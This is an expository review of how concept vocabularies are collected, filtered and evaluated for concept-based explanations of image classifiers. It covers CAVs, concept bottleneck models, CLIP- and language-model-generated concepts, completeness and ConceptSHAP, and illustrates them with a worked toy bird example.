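# Choosing the concepts for concept-based explanations of image classifiers: representing the classes without overlap

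## What a concept vocabulary is and what is asked of it

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a class such as "zebra" or "bedroom". It computes the class using millions of numbers, none of which has a name. Concept-based explanation methods account for the output in words people already use. An explanation might be that the classifier returned "parrot" largely because the bird has a hooked beak. A concept is a feature of an image that a person can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "has a hooked beak". The concepts a method may use in its explanations are its concept vocabulary. Someone has to choose them, usually from a larger set called the candidate pool.

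The older way to explain a classifier is to mark the pixels that most affected its output. Such a map can show that a bird's head mattered, but may not show whether the shape of the beak or the colour of the feathers made the difference. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from 2017 to mid-2023, gives this gap as a reason for the turn to concepts. It also found that "concept" is used for quite different things: attributes that people define, clusters of similar images that a network learns, typical pieces of training images, and phrases from written descriptions of a class. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a notion that a person can describe in natural language, such as "ear" or "fluffy ear", and reports that this is the most common usage.

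### Explaining a trained model afterwards

In the first of the two main forms, the analyst takes an existing classifier and, without retraining it, looks for traces of a concept in the network's internal numbers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the standard way of doing this. To define "striped", the analyst collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures (for some experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough). At a chosen layer, the network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV)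 for "striped".

The next step is to test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra". The analyst takes a zebra picture, shifts its internal numbers a tiny distance along the CAV, and checks whether the zebra score goes up. The sensitivity is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the picture's internal numbers at the chosen layer, h is the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score, and v is the CAV. The share of zebra pictures with a positive S is the concept's score for the class. Because any set of pictures yields a CAV, even a meaningless one, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

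Instead of collecting their own images, many studies use a probe dataset, a set of images that already have concept labels and that usually differ from the model's training images. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest method, in which researchers run the model on the probe images and then fit a weighted sum of the concept labels to reproduce its outputs. The paper's example for "bedroom" uses 37 concepts, starting with weights of +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table and +1.3 for sky. The most popular probe dataset, Broden, has labels for more than 1,190 concepts. Researchers have mostly chosen probe datasets by whether they have concept labels, so the vocabulary has often been determined by what an earlier project chose to label.

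### Building the classifier out of concepts

The second form puts the concepts inside the model. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first scores every concept in the vocabulary and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Classifiers with this design existed by 2009, as *CHOQOLATE* (2026) recounts, but they needed concept labels for every training image. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and modern version. The paper used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The last part of the model, the head, was a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplied every concept score by a weight and added up the results. Anyone can read the explanation off the weights. A person can also intervene by correcting a plainly wrong concept score and letting the head predict again.

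Using a bottleneck reduced accuracy modestly in those experiments. The best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, though the error rose to about 24% when Koh and colleagues trained the concept scorer without regard to the species. Because the attribute labels were noisy, the researchers took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow counted as having black wings. Each species therefore had one fixed row of 112 yes-or-no answers, and the vocabulary could separate two species only if their rows differed.

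Labelling thousands of photographs with a hundred attributes is slow, so most recent CBMs use CLIP instead. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers (a vector) in a shared space. CLIP was trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet, so that the vectors for an image and its own text point in nearly the same direction, while those for mismatched pairs point apart. To score the concept "hooked beak" in a photograph, one feeds the phrase to the text network and the photograph to the image network, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A higher cosine means a better match.

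CLIP removed the need for concept labels, so adding a concept to the vocabulary now takes a typed phrase instead of a round of annotation. But *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 CBM papers, points out that the method now depends on how well a pretrained model aligns images with words, and this alignment is doubtful for specialised subjects.

### Why the choice of words matters

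An explanation can contain only concepts from its vocabulary, and Kim and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that no interpretation of a network will cover all the concepts people have. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. The researchers had an algorithm cut images into pieces and group similar pieces, without telling it what to look for, and then measured which groups mattered to a widely used classifier. For "basketball", the most important group was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training images they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. An analyst who had listed only "ball", "hoop" and "wooden floor" would have received an explanation that left out the jerseys and gave no sign that anything was missing.

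Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that explanations of the same model can differ greatly. They explained a scene classifier twice by the same method, using two different probe datasets. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first dataset, and plaything and road with the second. Vocabulary may not account for all of this difference, since "grandstand" was also available in the second dataset, where it appears in the explanation of a car showroom. The images differed too. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of the pictures in one dataset and 0.5% in the other, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences caused much of the disagreement. Changing either the vocabulary or the images that give its words their meaning can therefore change the explanation.

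If a concept is missing from the vocabulary, an after-the-fact explanation is incomplete, but the classifier still works as before. In a CBM, the classifier can also suffer, because its head receives only the concept scores. If two classes agree on every concept in the vocabulary, the head has no legitimate way to tell them apart. Knab and colleagues state formally that once the concepts are known, the image should hold no further information about the class. If the vocabulary doesn't meet this condition, either accuracy drops or the scores begin to carry information that the concept names do not convey, a fault known as leakage.

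### Three requirements for a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues proposed three requirements for concepts that later work often repeats: meaningfulness, coherency and importance. A concept is meaningful if an example of it makes sense by itself and different people attach similar meanings to it. A patch of fur meets this requirement, unlike a single pixel. A concept is coherent if its examples look alike and look different from examples of other concepts. It is important for a class if the classifier needs it to be present to recognise members of that class correctly.

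These requirements are sensible, but they mostly apply to one concept at a time. A person can check whether "red breast" is meaningful, or whether a classifier needs it for robins, without knowing what else is in the vocabulary. Only coherency involves other concepts, and it requires only that their examples look different. It doesn't cover whether two different-looking concepts always appear together, or whether the full set of concepts is enough to separate the classes. Ghorbani and colleagues did partly test the set as a whole in their experiments. They added concepts back in order of importance to see how many the classifier needed, and the top five brought it to within 80% of its original accuracy. This tests whether a set is enough, but a set with two near-copies in it could still pass. They did not claim that their list was complete.

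A common numerical stand-in for importance is mutual information, which measures how much the answer to one question reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept X and a class Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) · log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of concept answer and class, and the P's are the proportions of images in which each occurs. Take a collection that is half flamingos and half crows, with "pink" true of every flamingo and no crow. Only two combinations occur, each in half the images, and each contributes ½ · log₂(½ / ¼) = ½. The total is 1 bit, exactly what it takes to settle a choice between two equally likely options. "Has feathers" is true of every image and so contributes 0 bits. The same formula works with a second concept in place of the class, and it then measures how much the two concepts tell about each other. This second use is what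 makes mutual information handy for judging a set. A zero does not make a concept false or meaningless, of course; it only means that within this collection the answer never varies with the class.

### Covering the classes without repetition

A vocabulary has to represent the classes, and an easy way to improve it is to add concepts. Each new concept may separate two classes that the existing ones did not distinguish. But adding concepts also introduces overlap, where two concepts mean nearly the same thing or mark nearly the same images, and dependence, where the presence of one concept changes the probability of another. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between greater capacity and more redundant concepts.

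Repeated concepts cause problems even when they don't affect accuracy. Suppose "red breast" and "red chest" always have the same score. A head that gives them weights of 2 and 0 makes the same predictions as one that gives them 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, so the credit each concept receives in the explanation is arbitrary. If the weights are 1 and 1, someone who corrects the score for "red breast" but overlooks "red chest" makes only half of the intended correction. Repetition also makes the list longer, and people can work with only a limited number of concepts at a time.

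Pruning near-copies risks removing the one concept that told two classes apart. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that cutting the number of concepts often lowers accuracy considerably. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares vocabularies of the most important concepts with random ones of the same size. The advantage of the important concepts shrank as the vocabularies grew, and at larger sizes the random ones did as well or slightly better, apparently because more of the images contained at least one of their concepts. Picking concepts by individual merit can evidently leave some images without any description.

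A concept set must be sufficient for the task and small enough to inspect, and Knab and colleagues list the conflict between these requirements among the central unsolved problems of the field. It is still unclear how severe the conflict is. The most optimistic recent evidence comes from *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a small selected vocabulary can stay close to the accuracy of an unrestricted model with about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods use. However, its candidates are patterns that a network discovered, and they are named only after selection. This is good evidence that compact sets exist, but weaker evidence that a person choosing among ready-made words would find one.

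In a toy example of this choice, four classes of bird, A to D, are equally frequent, and one image represents each class. The five candidate concepts are partly borrowed from Chen and colleagues' examples. A 1 means that a concept is present, and a 0 means that it is absent.

| Concept | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 "red breast" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c2 "red chest" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c3 "hooked beak" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
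| c4 "red breast with hooked beak" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c5 "has wings" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table is simpler than real data. CLIP would return graded scores with errors, and Knab and colleagues observe that in many CBMs a score of zero can mean that the concept is absent, that the evidence for it is weak, or that its presence is unknown. Here zero means absent, which matters for D because that bird can be recognised only by the concepts it lacks.

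With all five concepts in the vocabulary, the four columns differ, so a classifier can identify every bird, but the rows for c1 and c2 are the same. If both c3 and c4 are removed, A and B can't be told apart. Only c4 identifies a class by itself, and c5 is true of every bird in the table. The problem is to decide which of the five to keep.

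## Collecting and cleaning candidate concepts

The toy example started with five given concepts. A real project must first collect candidates, because later steps can only select from these. Knab and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In the first, experts or a language model supply the words, and the classifier then learns to detect them. In the second, an algorithm finds recurring patterns in a network's internal numbers, and a person or another model then names the patterns.

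### Lists that people have drawn up

Koh and colleagues took their 112 attributes from the bird dataset CUB, which has labels for 312, such as "has wing color:blue" and "has head pattern:spotted" (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2023). An expert list lacks any concept the experts did not think of, and its format creates duplicates. If a list records colour separately for each body part, a bird that is blue all over has several attributes for what most viewers would call one feature.

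A model may also be unable to detect a feature that experts have described. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) used the 312 attributes as the concept pool for two CLIP-based models, which reached concept accuracies of about 60% and 46%, compared with 72% for a CBM trained on the experts' labels.

Using a probe dataset such as Broden saves annotation work, but which concepts are missing depends on what the dataset was made for. A dataset labelled for indoor scenes may have labels for every piece of furniture but none for the markings that distinguish two finch species. Probe datasets also tend to contain overlapping concepts when they label both objects and their parts, since "bed" and "headboard" apply to many of the same images.

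### Phrases from a language model

Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the experts with GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. For each class, they asked it for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They ran each request twice and pooled the answers, which gave 177 phrases for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 9,087 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. LaBo, the method that Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language in a Bottle*, starts from a much larger pool of 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, which a second language model splits into short phrases.

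The alternative to GPT-3 at the time was ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday words. On four of the five datasets that Oikarinen and colleagues tried, GPT-3's phrases improved accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points over ConceptNet's. On CUB, the ConceptNet version reached only 2% accuracy, compared with 74% with GPT-3's phrases, because the database had no information about bird names such as "Groove billed Ani".

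Language models can list concepts for the wrong sense of an ambiguous class name. For the flower called bird of paradise, GPT-3 described birds until Yang and colleagues adjusted the prompt. The answers also vary from run to run. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports only moderate overlap in meaning among five vocabularies generated for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet vocabulary, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the concepts in the explanations and their weights could differ considerably. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a vocabulary contains the right concepts.

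Duplicates are almost inevitable because the language model describes one class at a time and words the same feature differently for each. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, try to prevent duplicates during generation by including in each prompt a batch of training images, the names of similar classes and the phrases already collected for that class. This should reduce repeats within a class, but the prompt leaves out phrases collected for other classes, so the lists for two similar birds can still contain different wordings of "red breast".

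### General word lists

A third source of concepts does not depend on the classes. Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted every noun phrase from several large sets of image captions and cleaned the roughly 20 million candidates down to about 5 million. For each photograph, the method retrieves the 2,048 phrases that CLIP scores highest and then fits a small weighted combination of them. A pool this large is unlikely to lack a common visual feature, but it can only contain phrases that people write in captions.

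The drawback is repetition. In one of the paper's illustrations, the phrases retrieved for a single image include both "big cat" and "large feline", and both "large paw" and "big forefoot". *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures the problem on another general list. The list's words fall into 120 clusters of synonyms and related terms, with a median of about 110 words each. The 25 most active concepts for a class came from a median of 16 clusters, and from only 9 without the component that adjusts each concept's contribution. Related words aren't always duplicates, so these figures measure repetition only roughly.

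Double meanings are also a problem with general lists. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used the 20,000 most common English words and found the bird "drake" linked to "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric", because the text encoder associated the name more strongly with the musician than with the duck.

### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

All these sources can supply words for things the network cannot detect. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, avoid this by starting from what the network already represents. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites CLIP's numbers for an image, a, as a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds a from that list. Training minimises

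‖â − a‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|,

where â is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises the use of many entries at once. The researchers trained the SAE on a general collection of web images, with no class names and no concept labels.

Each entry in the long list is an unnamed feature with its own direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction whenever the feature is active. To name a feature, Rao and colleagues compare its direction with the CLIP text vectors of 20,000 common words and choose the word with the highest cosine similarity. The same named features can then be used for any classification task, with a new linear head for each task. On ImageNet, this method reached 72.9% accuracy in 2024, compared with 67.5% for Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free CBM and 73.3% for an unrestricted linear classifier on the same CLIP network.

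There was some evidence that the names were meaningful. In a test where the background of bird photographs misled the classifier, keeping only the bird-related concepts raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%. But the further a feature's direction lay from its assigned word, the less people saw a common theme in the images that most activated it. Some features apparently don't correspond to anything a person would name.

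The concepts this route misses depend on the network and its training images. Rao and colleagues suspect that their features cover whole objects better than the body parts of animals, so a concept such as "hooked beak" may be missing. The route can also make distinct features look like duplicates. Two features both received the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Once the researchers added those longer names to the word list, each feature got the right one. Merging features because they share a name, as Rao and colleagues did in one of their tests, can therefore erase a real distinction.

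### Cleaning the pool step by step

Most recent cleaning procedures descend from the five filters of label-free CBM. Oikarinen and colleagues published the whole sequence for CIFAR-10:

| Filter | Phrase deleted if | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | longer than 30 characters | 3 | 174 |
| Similarity to a class name | cosine above 0.85 | 10 | 164 |
| Similarity to another concept | cosine above 0.9 | 10 | 154 |
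| Presence in the images | mean of its five highest CLIP scores below 0.25 | 7 | 147 |
| Accuracy of the trained detector | match with CLIP's scores below 0.45 | 5 | 142 |

The length filter keeps the explanations readable. The second filter prevents explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat". For this filter and the next, the researchers combine the cosine similarities from two text encoders, CLIP's and one trained only on sentences. Other methods check whether a phrase literally contains a class name. Wang and Paschke discard any phrase that does, while Yang and colleagues cut out the name and keep the rest. If a class is called "robin", Wang and Paschke's rule would remove the phrase "robin's red breast". Yang and colleagues' rule would shorten it to roughly "red breast", which saves a useful concept but may add another duplicate.

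Deleting phrases by their similarity to class names can also remove informative concepts. This step deleted ten phrases, including "animal", as too close to "dog", and "vehicle", as too close to "automobile". Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles, so if the classes are equally frequent, either word carries 0.97 bits of information about the class, close to the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no concept. The researchers had asked GPT-3 for superclasses, and the filter then deleted two of the most informative ones. Accuracy didn't suffer, presumably because phrases such as "four wheels" carried much of the same information.

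The third filter removes near-duplicates such as "4 wheels" and "four wheels", or "the ocean" and "the sea". It accounts for most of the removals from large pools. Without it, the ImageNet vocabulary would have had 6,515 concepts instead of 4,380. Wang and Paschke use the same cut-off of 0.9, but they compute cosine similarity with CLIP's text encoder alone. Different encoders can give the same pair of phrases different similarities, so the cut-off may not be equally strict in both methods.

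The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that are absent from the images, but it measures how strongly CLIP responds to them, so it can also remove concepts that are present. For CIFAR-10 it deleted "legs" and "long legs", although the dataset has many images of horses and deer. CLIP responds weakly to CIFAR's low-resolution images, so Oikarinen and colleagues had to vary the cut-off, using 0.25 for the two CIFAR datasets, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365.

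The last filter runs after the model has learned a detector for each concept. It compares the detector's outputs on held-out images with CLIP's scores for the concept's phrase, after standardising and cubing both so that the strongest responses count most. "A wheel" failed this test. An earlier filter had kept "four wheels" over "4 wheels".

Oikarinen and colleagues chose the cut-offs mainly by trial and error, and later projects have mostly reused or adjusted them. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) keeps the 30-character limit. For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) allows 50 characters, uses a similarity cut-off of 0.9 for class names as well as for other concepts, and drops a phrase if its best match with any training image scores below 0.2. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a filter to remove words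 such as "object" and "entity", which apply to too many images to be useful. It represents text in a curved space with general terms near the centre, and deletes the roughly 20% of phrases closest to the centre. This filter was critical for the paper's own models but made little difference to ordinary ones.

Such a filter might remove "has wings" from the toy pool, which would be right because all four classes are birds. In a dataset of birds and mammals, the same phrase would be among the best available. A filter that uses only the text cannot distinguish the two cases.

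### Removing what a picture cannot show

Language models also generate phrases that don't describe appearance. In *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) found phrases such as "most common type of precancerous lesion in the united states" in a pool for photographs of skin disease. They proposed a visual activation score, the standard deviation of a phrase's CLIP scores across a set of unlabelled images. If a phrase's CLIP score hardly changes from one image to the next, the phrase probably doesn't describe anything visible. They added the visual activation score to LaBo's selection score, so such a phrase scores lower but isn't excluded by a fixed cut-off.

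The study used 10,015 images in seven classes. With one labelled image per class, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 53.2%. The gain was between 0.5 and 3.1 points with two to sixteen images per class, and 0.2 points with the full training set. The large gain with one image should be treated with some caution, because results at these sizes were erratic. In the same table, an ordinary linear classifier's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 44.9% when the number of images per class went from two to four. Still, a larger gain with very few images makes sense, because both LaBo's selection and the head need plenty of labelled images to learn to ignore a useless phrase.

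A concept can be visible without varying across images. In the toy table, "has wings" has a standard deviation of 0 even though wings are visible, while "red breast" and "hooked beak" have 0.5 and "red breast with hooked beak" has 0.43. The presence filter of label-free CBM would keep "has wings" because it uses only the highest scores. A phrase can also vary without describing the disease. For example, "nose, ears, lips, and hands" refers to places on the body, but it was among the five highest-scoring phrases in the skin study.

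Newer tests also find modest effects on accuracy. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) studies models that learn new classes in stages. Filtering concepts raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.7% on one dataset, which is within the reported variation, and from 82.5% to 83.7% on CUB. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) removes concepts according to an entropy-based measure of how well they suit the dataset. This worked better than removing the same number at random. The first concepts removed were mostly random ones, though, which are easier to filter out than a plausible sentence about a bird's song.

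Plausible phrases still get through the filters. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) inspected the filtered CUB vocabularies of three published methods. Label-free CBM still had "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", LaBo had "song is a trill", and a third method had "a trackpad or mouse". One likely reason is that CLIP learned from captions, which mention things the picture doesn't show. A phrase about a crow's call may score highly on pictures of crows because the words often occur together.

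Oikarinen and colleagues did not expect filtering to improve accuracy, so the lack of a gain is not a reason to skip it. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 86.3% with all five filters and 86.6% with none, but the explanations differed. In the unfiltered model, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "bed" had a small positive weight.

### Where comparing the wording goes wrong

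A text filter compares how concepts are worded, so it can keep duplicates and delete concepts that differ in meaning. Suppose, as a crude model of an encoder, that each word is a unit vector at right angles to all the others, and that a phrase is the sum of its words. Two phrases of n distinct words each that differ in just one word then have a cosine of (n − 1)/n. "Red breast" and "red chest" score 1/2, so the filter keeps both, although they mark exactly the same birds. Two eleven-word descriptions that are identical except for "red" and "blue" score 10/11, or about 0.91, so the filter deletes one of them. If that colour was the only difference between two species, they can no longer be distinguished using the remaining concepts.

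Real encoders put "breast" close to "chest", which makes the first error less common. But they probably also put "red" fairly close to "blue", since the two words appear in similar sentences, and this makes the second error worse. The 30-character limit helps somewhat, because short phrases share fewer words.

The published CIFAR-10 deletions include a case similar to the colour example. The near-duplicate filter removed both "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" because each was too similar to "a large body". A boxy body suggests a truck and a muscular one suggests a horse, but "a large body" fits both.

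The order of comparison also affects which phrases are kept. Wang and Paschke go through the list from the top and, for each phrase they keep, remove every later phrase whose cosine similarity to it exceeds 0.9. For example, three concepts from the toy table could have these invented similarities: 0.92 between "red breast" and "red breast with hooked beak", 0.91 between "hooked beak" and "red breast with hooked beak", and 0.70 between the two short phrases.

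If the short phrases come first, both stay and the long one is removed. The remaining two concepts give birds A to D the patterns 11, 10, 01 and 00, so all four can be told apart. If the long phrase comes first, both short ones are removed, and the single remaining concept identifies A but can't distinguish B, C and D, even though the phrases, similarities and cut-off are the same. In a generated pool, the order may depend only on how the classes were listed or when the language model produced each answer. Sorting the pool beforehand would at least make the order deliberate. Putting the shortest phrases first, for instance, would keep the better pair in this example.

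## Measuring how well a vocabulary represents the classes

Even a clean pool contains too many concepts for an explanation, so choosing among them requires a measure of how well a vocabulary represents the classes. A vocabulary can represent classes in at least three ways. It can let a classifier tell them apart, describe the typical members of each class, or match the features a particular trained model relies on, whether or not a person would mention them.

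Describing classes is different from telling them apart. In the toy table, "has wings" is true of all four birds, so it describes every class but distinguishes none. "Red breast" and "hooked beak" together distinguish all four birds, but D has neither, so a vocabulary of only these two concepts contains nothing that is true of D. One simple measure of how well a concept describes a class is the share of the class's images in which the concept is present. This share is 1 for "has wings" in every class, and 0 for both "red breast" and "hooked beak" in D.

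A vocabulary that separates the classes may still omit evidence the model uses. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier of 50 kinds of animal and found that a grass texture was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A vocabulary of body parts might separate all 50 animals, but it would leave out the grass.

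### Completeness

The best-known measure comes from the same paper and mostly concerns telling classes apart, with some connection to the model. Yeh and colleagues split a trained model into an early part, which turns an image into internal numbers, and a late part, which turns those numbers into class probabilities. Each concept is a direction in the internal space, like a CAV. For every patch of an image, they compute how far its internal numbers point in each concept's direction and set low values to zero, since a low value only means that the patch isn't close to the concept. These are the concept scores. They then train a small network, g, to rebuild the internal numbers from the concept scores alone, pass the rebuilt numbers through the unchanged late part of the model, and record the accuracy. The completeness of the set is

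η = (best accuracy from the concept scores − chance accuracy) / (model's accuracy − chance accuracy).

A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than guessing, and 1 means that they recover all of the model's accuracy.

Suppose a classifier identifies all four toy birds correctly. Chance accuracy is 0.25, so the denominator is 0.75. The concept "red breast" alone separates A and B from C and D, but the choice within each pair is still a guess. Accuracy is therefore 0.5, and completeness is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33.

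| Vocabulary | Groups it separates | Best accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| c5 "has wings" | ABCD | 0.25 | 0 |
| c1 "red breast" | AB, CD | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| c1 and c2 "red chest" | AB, CD | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| c4 "red breast with hooked beak" | A, BCD | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| c1 and c4 | A, B, CD | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| c1 and c3 "hooked beak" | A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 1 |

Adding "red chest" to a vocabulary that already contains "red breast" doesn't change its completeness. The set of c1, c2 and c3 has a completeness of 1, and so does the set of c1 and c3. Completeness can therefore be used to detect a vocabulary that is too small, but not one that is repetitive. It also ignores some differences in information. "Red breast" carries 1 bit about the class and c4 carries only 0.81, but they have the same completeness because it measures only how often the best guess is right.

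Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and adding up the scores of individual concepts may not give the completeness of the set. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a class that depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. If any one concept is missing from the set, the rest predict the class no better than chance, so completeness is 0. The full set has a completeness of 1, but a procedure that scored each concept on its own would reject them all.

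The result also depends on what g can compute. In the two-concept version of this example, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, which gives an accuracy of 0.75 and a completeness of 0.5. A flexible network would reach 1 on both. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. For a CBM with a linear head, it makes more sense to measure completeness with the head itself, because a flexible g may raise the score by using information that the head can't use.

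High completeness doesn't prove that the concepts reproduce the model's decisions. The formula compares predictions with the true labels, so two systems that are each 90% accurate can make mistakes on different images and disagree on up to 20% of all images. Using the model's own later layers to make the concept-based predictions limits this disagreement but doesn't rule it out. A direct check would count how often the concept-based predictions match the model's. Leakage can also inflate the score, because g can use any information in the concept scores.

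### Dividing the credit among concepts

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to discover concepts. They adjust the concept directions and g together so that the correct classes become more probable, and they add two terms to keep the concepts interpretable. One rewards each concept for being close to its nearest image patches. The other subtracts a penalty for similarity between concepts:

λ₂ · (average of cⱼ · cₖ over all pairs of different concepts),

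where each c is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty.

On the animal dataset this produced 70 concepts, but some were near-duplicates. The researchers afterwards removed one of any two concepts whose dot product was above 0.95, which left 53. Averaging over all pairs probably weakened the penalty. Seventy concepts form 2,415 pairs, so one pair of exact copies raises the average by only about 0.0004, and the completeness term does not discourage copies.

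When the number of concepts is fixed and small, completeness indirectly discourages repetition, because a duplicate takes the place of a useful concept. The paper's synthetic test shows this. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape, but only five determined the labels, and each method had to find five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the patches closest to each concept and named the shape they had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes from Yeh and colleagues' concepts, compared with an average of 3.0 from Ghorbani and colleagues' method and about 3.8 from two standard ways of finding patterns in data. The other methods missed shapes partly because the same shape appeared under several concepts. However, the shapes occurred independently of one another, which features of real animals seldom do.

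To divide the credit for a set's completeness, the paper introduces ConceptSHAP, an application of the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each one raises completeness when it arrives. A concept's ConceptSHAP score is its average contribution:

sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with cᵢ) − η(S) ],

where m is the number of concepts, S runs over every subset that lacks concept i, and |S| is the size of that subset. The scores add up to the completeness of the whole set. Two concepts that always make the same contribution get equal scores, and one that never contributes gets 0.

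With only c1 and c3 in the vocabulary, whichever comes first adds 0.33 and the other adds 0.67, so each scores 0.5, the average over the two orders. With all five toy concepts, "hooked beak" scores 0.417, "red breast", "red chest" and "red breast with hooked beak" each score 0.194, and "has wings" scores 0.

These scores describe each concept's contribution within the full vocabulary, and they can mislead anyone who uses them to shorten it. Someone who wants to keep two concepts would take "hooked beak" and then find "red breast", "red chest" and "red breast with hooked beak" tied. Either of the first two would complete the set, but the third would bring it only to 0.67. Including a copy of "red breast" has also lowered its score from 0.5, although it is as useful as before. It would be safer to delete one concept, recompute the scores and repeat. Computing the scores exactly is impractical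 for large sets, since 53 concepts have about 9 million billion subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimated the scores by regression.

### Concepts with several dimensions

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept such as "wheel", which looks different from the side and from the front. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) lets each concept occupy a subspace with several dimensions. Its method, HU-MCD, extends the earlier MCD.

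HU-MCD cuts training images into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. It runs each region through the classifier with the rest of the image masked out, then groups regions whose activations lie close to a shared subspace. For each group, principal component analysis finds the few directions along which the activations vary most, and these directions define the concept. The part of the activation space that the concepts don't cover becomes a residual subspace.

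HU-MCD measures completeness from the model's weights, without training a g. At the last hidden layer, a class score is a weighted sum of the internal numbers, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the residual. Suppose an image has internal numbers (1, 1, 1), the weights for "zebra" are (2, 1, 2), and a "stripes" concept covers the first two dimensions. Stripes contribute 2 + 1 = 3 to the zebra score and the residual contributes 2, for a total of 5. Splitting the weights in the same way gives a concept's importance for the whole class. In the paper's illustration, the completeness is 0.66, and the most important concept accounts for 0.17.

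The contributions always add up to the class score, even if the subspaces are meaningless, because the residual is included in the sum. Only a small residual is evidence that the vocabulary represents the class well, and simply giving the concepts more dimensions can make it small. If the concepts cover every dimension of the layer, the residual is zero whatever they mean. A completeness score of this kind should therefore be reported with the number of dimensions the concepts use.

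The user study shows why completeness isn't enough. The 41 participants saw a highlighted region of an image and chose which of five concepts it belonged to. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD's concepts, 43% with those of Ghorbani and colleagues' method and 31% with MCD's, compared with 20% for random choice. MCD has the same completeness relation as HU-MCD, but many of its concepts were so alike that people couldn't tell them apart. People found 50% of MCD's concepts and 67% of HU-MCD's recognisable. When Grobrügge and colleagues counted only concepts that received distinct descriptions, these shares fell to 38% and 61%.

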